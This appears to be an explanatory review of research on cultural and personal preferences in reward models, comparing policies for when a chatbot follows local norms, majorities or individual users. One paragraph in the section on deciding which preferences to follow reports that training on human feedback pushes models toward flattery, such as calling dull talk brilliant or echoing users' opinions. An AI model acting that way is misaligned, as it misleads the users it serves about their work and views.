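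*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with unstated norms. In one scenario, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift. One reply advises opening it in front of the group, and another advises thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. The second is polite, but according to the norm in the dataset, Germans open a gift when they receive it. General reward models scored the second reply higher, while CRISP scored the first higher.

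Yuan and colleagues took 1,629 norms from three existing collections and used language models to turn them into everyday scenarios. One model was tested on whether it could infer the right action without being given the norm. If it failed, or if the text revealed the norm, other models revised the scenario. This produced 4,192 questions about 19 cultures. A language model that was given the norm then scored possible replies, and the researchers converted the scores into preference pairs to train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The finished model receives the name of the culture, the scenario and the question, but not the norm.

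In one test, each reward model chose the best of 16 replies to each of 222 new questions, and a language model rated the chosen replies from 1 to 5. Random choice averaged 3.60. The 4-billion-parameter version of CRISP averaged 3.92, and a general reward model with 70 billion parameters averaged 3.83. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark, CRISP raised the score from 56.9 to 60.2, while all seven general reward models did slightly worse than random choice.

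Yuan and colleagues checked their automatic rater against people, who agreed with it about as well as they agreed with one another. But both the people and the rater were assessing cultural appropriateness. CRISP learns how Germans should behave according to a list of norms, and no German reader chose between the replies in its training data. It is therefore better suited to advice about how to behave than to questions such as how gently a chatbot should correct a German user.

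Written reasoning can also help predict people's choices. *PALMs* (2026) uses reasons based on psychological concepts such as values, personality and cultural norms. Without training on the task, it predicted 68.7% of Brazilian participants' choices in PRISM, compared with 63.5% for Google's Gemini. For Indian participants, it predicted 64.2%, compared with Gemini's 59.3%.

### Choosing a design

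These methods need different amounts of data and fail in different ways.

| Design | Data needed | Result for a group with no data | Risk of stereotyping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pooled model, group not visible | Least | The pooled compromise | Low, but minorities get the majority's style |
| One pooled model, language in the prompt | Native judgments in each language | An unpredictable mixture of what it learned from other languages | Treats everyone who writes in a language alike |
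| Separate models | A full dataset per group | No model | Treats everyone in a group alike |
| Shared weights plus group deviations | Shared weights use all the data, and each group needs some of its own | The shared weights | Lower, because weakly supported deviations shrink |
| SCPO | A global model and some judgments per country | The global model | Lower, but it also mutes real differences |
| Judging by a norm | Written norms or examples with known answers | Whatever the language model already believes about the group | Highest, because a norm can be false or outdated |

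Even an accurate group weight is wrong for some of the group's members, such as the 18% of Community Alignment annotators who preferred paragraphs to lists. A norm-based judge can make this worse by treating a tendency as a rule. Yuan and colleagues caution against using their model to make assumptions about individuals based on their cultural identity.

When a preference doesn't differ between groups, the developer should estimate a single weight from everyone's judgments, because separate models would only add noise. This includes the preference for correctness on facts that are true everywhere, which English data can help estimate.

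When groups give a feature different weights, a reward model with shared weights plus a deviation for each group fits best. It preserves what the groups agree on and gives a new group the shared weights as a starting point. If the language of the prompt reliably identifies the group and native data are plentiful, a pooled model can learn the group differences without explicit deviations. English doesn't reliably identify the group, so the developer would have to supply it or let users state what they want.

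When languages differ in realization, the developer should correct the feature and leave its weight alone. Suppose English and Hebrew readers both give softness a weight of 1, but a literal Hebrew translation sounds only a fifth as soft as the English original. A reward model that treats the two phrases as equally soft will learn a Hebrew weight of 0.2. When a native writer produces a Hebrew correction that is as soft as the English original, the model will undervalue it by 0.8 points. The developer could fix the feature by, for example, training the model to predict native readers' ratings of how soft each reply sounds as well as their choices, so that the weight on softness can stay the same in both languages.

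Think-as-Locals and CRISP mostly supply knowledge about customs and facts. This is useful when groups want the same thing, such as advice that won't embarrass them at a farewell party, but the right answer depends on where they are. They could also help with realization if their criteria covered wording, such as which phrases count as polite in Hebrew.

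## Deciding which local preferences a model should follow

Once a developer knows what each group prefers, someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should follow those preferences. Preference data can't settle this, because a preference's popularity doesn't determine whether it is good.

A preference can survive translation and still not be worth following. For example, readers in every country might prefer a reply that calls a user's dull talk brilliant. Training on human choices seems to push models toward such flattery. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models trained on human feedback tend to repeat users' opinions back to them.

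Someone may want blunt criticism in a country where most people soften it. A chatbot can follow this minority preference without harming anyone.

### Four policies

Two cases help to compare the main policies. In the first, a user gets the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall wrong. This user likes blunt corrections, but 70% of readers in the country prefer softened ones. In the second, a user in the same country asks for a persuasive speech on why the local school should turn away a minority's children, and 70% of readers there would rather see the speech than a refusal.

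| Policy | The wrong date | The speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed floor for truth and safety, local style above it | Softened correction | Refusal |
| Follow the national majority | Softened correction | Full speech |
| Follow the individual | Blunt correction | Full speech |
| Offer several answers | Both versions | The speech's view beside opposing ones |

Kirk and colleagues defend a version of the fixed floor. They would require the company that supplies the model to block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. That company, or one that builds an app on the model, may add its own rules, such as presenting several views on whether to legalize cannabis. Within those limits, individual users choose how the model behaves, whatever their country's majority prefers. On this view, a user might reasonably have a rude or sarcastic chatbot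 but not a racist or extremist one.

The compulsory part of this floor depends on national law, so a country that bans criticism of its ruler could impose the same ban on chatbots. The speech against the minority's children might be legal there, which would leave the decision to the company. The compulsory part also doesn't require answers to be true. A company that wants the same minimum standard of truth and safety everywhere has to adopt it voluntarily and defend it as its own judgment.

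Tests of cultural alignment often use a national average as the target. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), for example, prompts models to answer as a person from a given country and rates answers as better when they are closer to that country's averages. This method is a sensible way to measure whether a model can represent a country, but it gives only a weak reason to impose the average on everyone who lives there.

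*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a related idea, distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as the population would. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for simulating or studying a population, for example to try out a survey. As a policy for a chatbot's style, it would do worse than majority rule. If 70% of readers prefer softened corrections, a chatbot that softened 70% of its corrections at random would suit a reader 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always softened them would do so 70% of the time. Neither policy protects the children. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model matched to a population will repeat common opinions even when they are harmful.

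Following the individual is a form of what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates this with user sovereignty. But the perspective can belong to a whole country or to one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism, so a developer can't use the concept alone to decide which to follow. For the correction, the user's own wish is the better guide, since nobody else has to read it. That argument doesn't apply to the speech, because any harm would fall on the children. Sorensen and colleagues accept such a limit and call for models that people can steer within an acceptable range.

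Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable answers when a question has no single correct one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do this, whereas an earlier system used several community-specific models and another model to summarize their answers.

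This works well for a question like whether to legalize cannabis. It is pointless for the correction, because a user who gets both versions has already read the one they dislike. It is risky for the speech, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and 70% qualifies. They suggest reducing false balance by stating how much support each view has, but here that would only make the exclusion look more respectable. However, their definition allows extra restrictions for safety, which would keep the speech out.

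So the other three policies all need a minimum standard before they can handle the speech. Once that standard is in place, a developer can combine the three. The user's stated preference can decide the style of replies, with the local majority's taste as the default until the user states one. When people disagree about values, the chatbot can offer several answers.

Deciding who should set the floor is harder. Outsiders may not recognize a local harm, and a local majority may share the prejudice behind it. In the school case, members of the minority should have a say, even though they would be outvoted.

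### When a norm and a preference conflict

A local norm can also differ from what local people would do themselves. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) showed 200 people in five countries short scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicted with a personal preference. In one, a guest at a communal meal could either wait for the host to serve them or take food when ready. Participants said what they would do and what most people in that situation would consider appropriate. The second question measures what participants think others expect, which may differ from what participants think others should do.

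| Participants' country | Would follow the norm themselves | Said most people would consider following it appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 58% | 70% |
| India | 76% | 81% |
| United Kingdom | 76% | 78% |
| United States | 77% | 73% |
| South Africa | 66% | 59% |

Comparing countries is risky because their participants read different mixtures of scenarios. It is easier to interpret the gap, within one country, between how often people followed norms and how often they thought others expected them to. Brazilians followed norms 12 points less often than they thought others expected, while South Africans followed them 7 points more often. With perhaps 40 people per country, only the Brazilian gap looks clearly larger than chance would produce.

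What people consider a local norm can differ sharply from what they would do themselves. In one scenario about Brazilian hospitality, a guest who avoids caffeine late in the day is offered coffee. Of the Brazilian respondents, 80% said most people would consider it appropriate to accept the coffee, but only 20% would accept it themselves. The group was tiny, probably five people, but a chatbot that enforced the norm would be giving advice that most of them wouldn't take.

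People were also less strict about their own country's norms. They would follow the norm in 66% of scenarios set in their own country, 75% of those set in a nearby country and 79% of those set in a distant one. They also agreed with one another least about their own country. The scenarios differed too, so familiarity may not explain all of this. Still, the pattern is a reason to be suspicious of norms written down by outsiders, who may treat a custom as a firm rule when locals see room for exceptions.

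Borah and colleagues gave the same questions in English to GPT-5.4-mini and five small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When asked what they would personally do, the models followed the norm between 35% (OLMo) and 89% (Qwen) of the time, compared with an average of about 71% across the five groups of people. GPT-5.4-mini was the best of the six at varying its answers where people disagreed, but even it did so only weakly (a correlation of 0.24).

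These differences don't show that each model has a stable tendency to follow norms. On the survey, Llama followed the norm 76% of the time and Mistral 57%. On a larger set of scenarios from the same source, where the prompt asked whether the person should follow the norm, Llama answered yes 55% of the time and Mistral 99%. The order of the options also mattered in one check, where OLMo chose the norm 42% of the time when it came first and 88% when it came second. A developer who wants a chatbot to balance norms and preferences in a particular way will have to train and test it with many wordings.

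### Guessing which culture applies

To apply a local default, a system has to guess which culture is relevant, and the easiest clue to get is the language of the prompt. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested how much this clue helps by putting 63 survey questions to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 11 languages. The questions came from the World Values Survey and a survey associated with Geert Hofstede that measures traits such as a country's individualism. The study paired each language with one country and correlated the models' answers with people's answers across countries, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

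| What varied in the prompt | Hofstede's survey | World Values Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Language and a named nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| A named nationality, always in English | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes mostly didn't match real differences between countries. The models' answers to Hindi prompts correlated at 0.70 with Americans' average answers and only 0.25 with Indians'. Language did help on some topics, such as casual sex (0.62) and the importance of religion (0.55). People's answers on homosexuality varied widely between countries, but in most languages the models answered that it was justifiable.

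The models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond to language differently. The test also asked them to answer as a member of the public, which is a different task from giving that person a useful reply.

Naming a nationality worked better but sometimes produced caricatures. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". Gemini, asked about the ideal job for a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

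Even a model that knew every country's norms would often apply the wrong ones. It might do so for a nurse who moved from Turkey to Berlin, a student in Delhi who switches between Hindi and English, or a Brazilian engineer who writes to the chatbot in English for work.

If the system relies on language, the nurse gets German manners when she writes in German, whether or not she has adopted them. The student gets different manners with each switch of language. This may occasionally be right, since bilinguals do react differently to jokes and hedges in their two languages, but it would only be a guess. The engineer probably gets American manners. He may also sound curt because he doesn't know the usual softening phrases in English, and a system that copies his tone would treat a gap in his English as a preference for bluntness.

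A model can use the nurse's location to find the right emergency number, but location is a much weaker guide to how she likes to hear criticism. It can't show which of Delhi's many communities matters for the student. If the engineer travels to Texas for a week, his preferences don't change.

Asking users what they want avoids most of these errors but takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues worry that minorities will have to do most of the work of adapting the system. The engineer might not know the English words for the register he wants. What the system asks also matters, because a model can follow "I prefer blunt feedback" directly but may fill in the rest from stereotypes if the user says "I'm Turkish." When Borah and colleagues told models a participant's country, age and gender, OLMo and Qwen came closer to people's answers, but DeepSeek moved further away.

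A sensible system would therefore use location for local facts, reply in the user's language, and keep its default manner mild and easy to change. It would record the nurse's request for blunt feedback, but not a guess about her culture. Kirk and colleagues warn that such guesses put people into categories without their consent, and they cite a rule from an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, against making assumptions about the user.

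### Adjusting only low-risk features

Some researchers would limit what personalization can change. Movva and colleagues argue for adjusting only selected features. For example, a developer could let a user's past choices determine whether replies come as paragraphs or lists, but not which political or moral values they express. This would give users the format they prefer without putting them in an ideological echo chamber. Kirk and colleagues think tone and style create few risks, so they would go further and perhaps give users complete freedom over both.

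Local preferences about format are good candidates for a model to follow, but preferences about tone can express hierarchy. Suppose a user asks for two messages, one to a manager and one to a cleaner, in a language with formal and familiar words for "you". If most local annotators prefer the formal word for the manager and the familiar one for the cleaner, a model that follows them treats the cleaner as an inferior, however friendly the rest of the message is.

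The choice of language can exclude people too. In one of Borah and colleagues' scenarios, a visitor to an office in Spain can speak Valencian with the host, as custom suggests, or Spanish. Llama and Qwen always accepted Spanish, and Mistral never did. This choice can be a matter of respect to people who speak a minority language, even though a developer might see it as one of convenience.

A better test of risk is whether a choice affects anyone besides the user who made it. Choosing paragraphs or blunt feedback carries little risk because only the user reads the response. The message to the cleaner affects someone else, so a chatbot might use the formal word for both recipients unless the user explains the relationship.

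Tone can interfere with accuracy even in replies that only the user reads. A user may reasonably ask for gentle corrections, but the chatbot has failed to correct a mistake if it hints so delicately that the user still says in a speech that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 instead of 1989.
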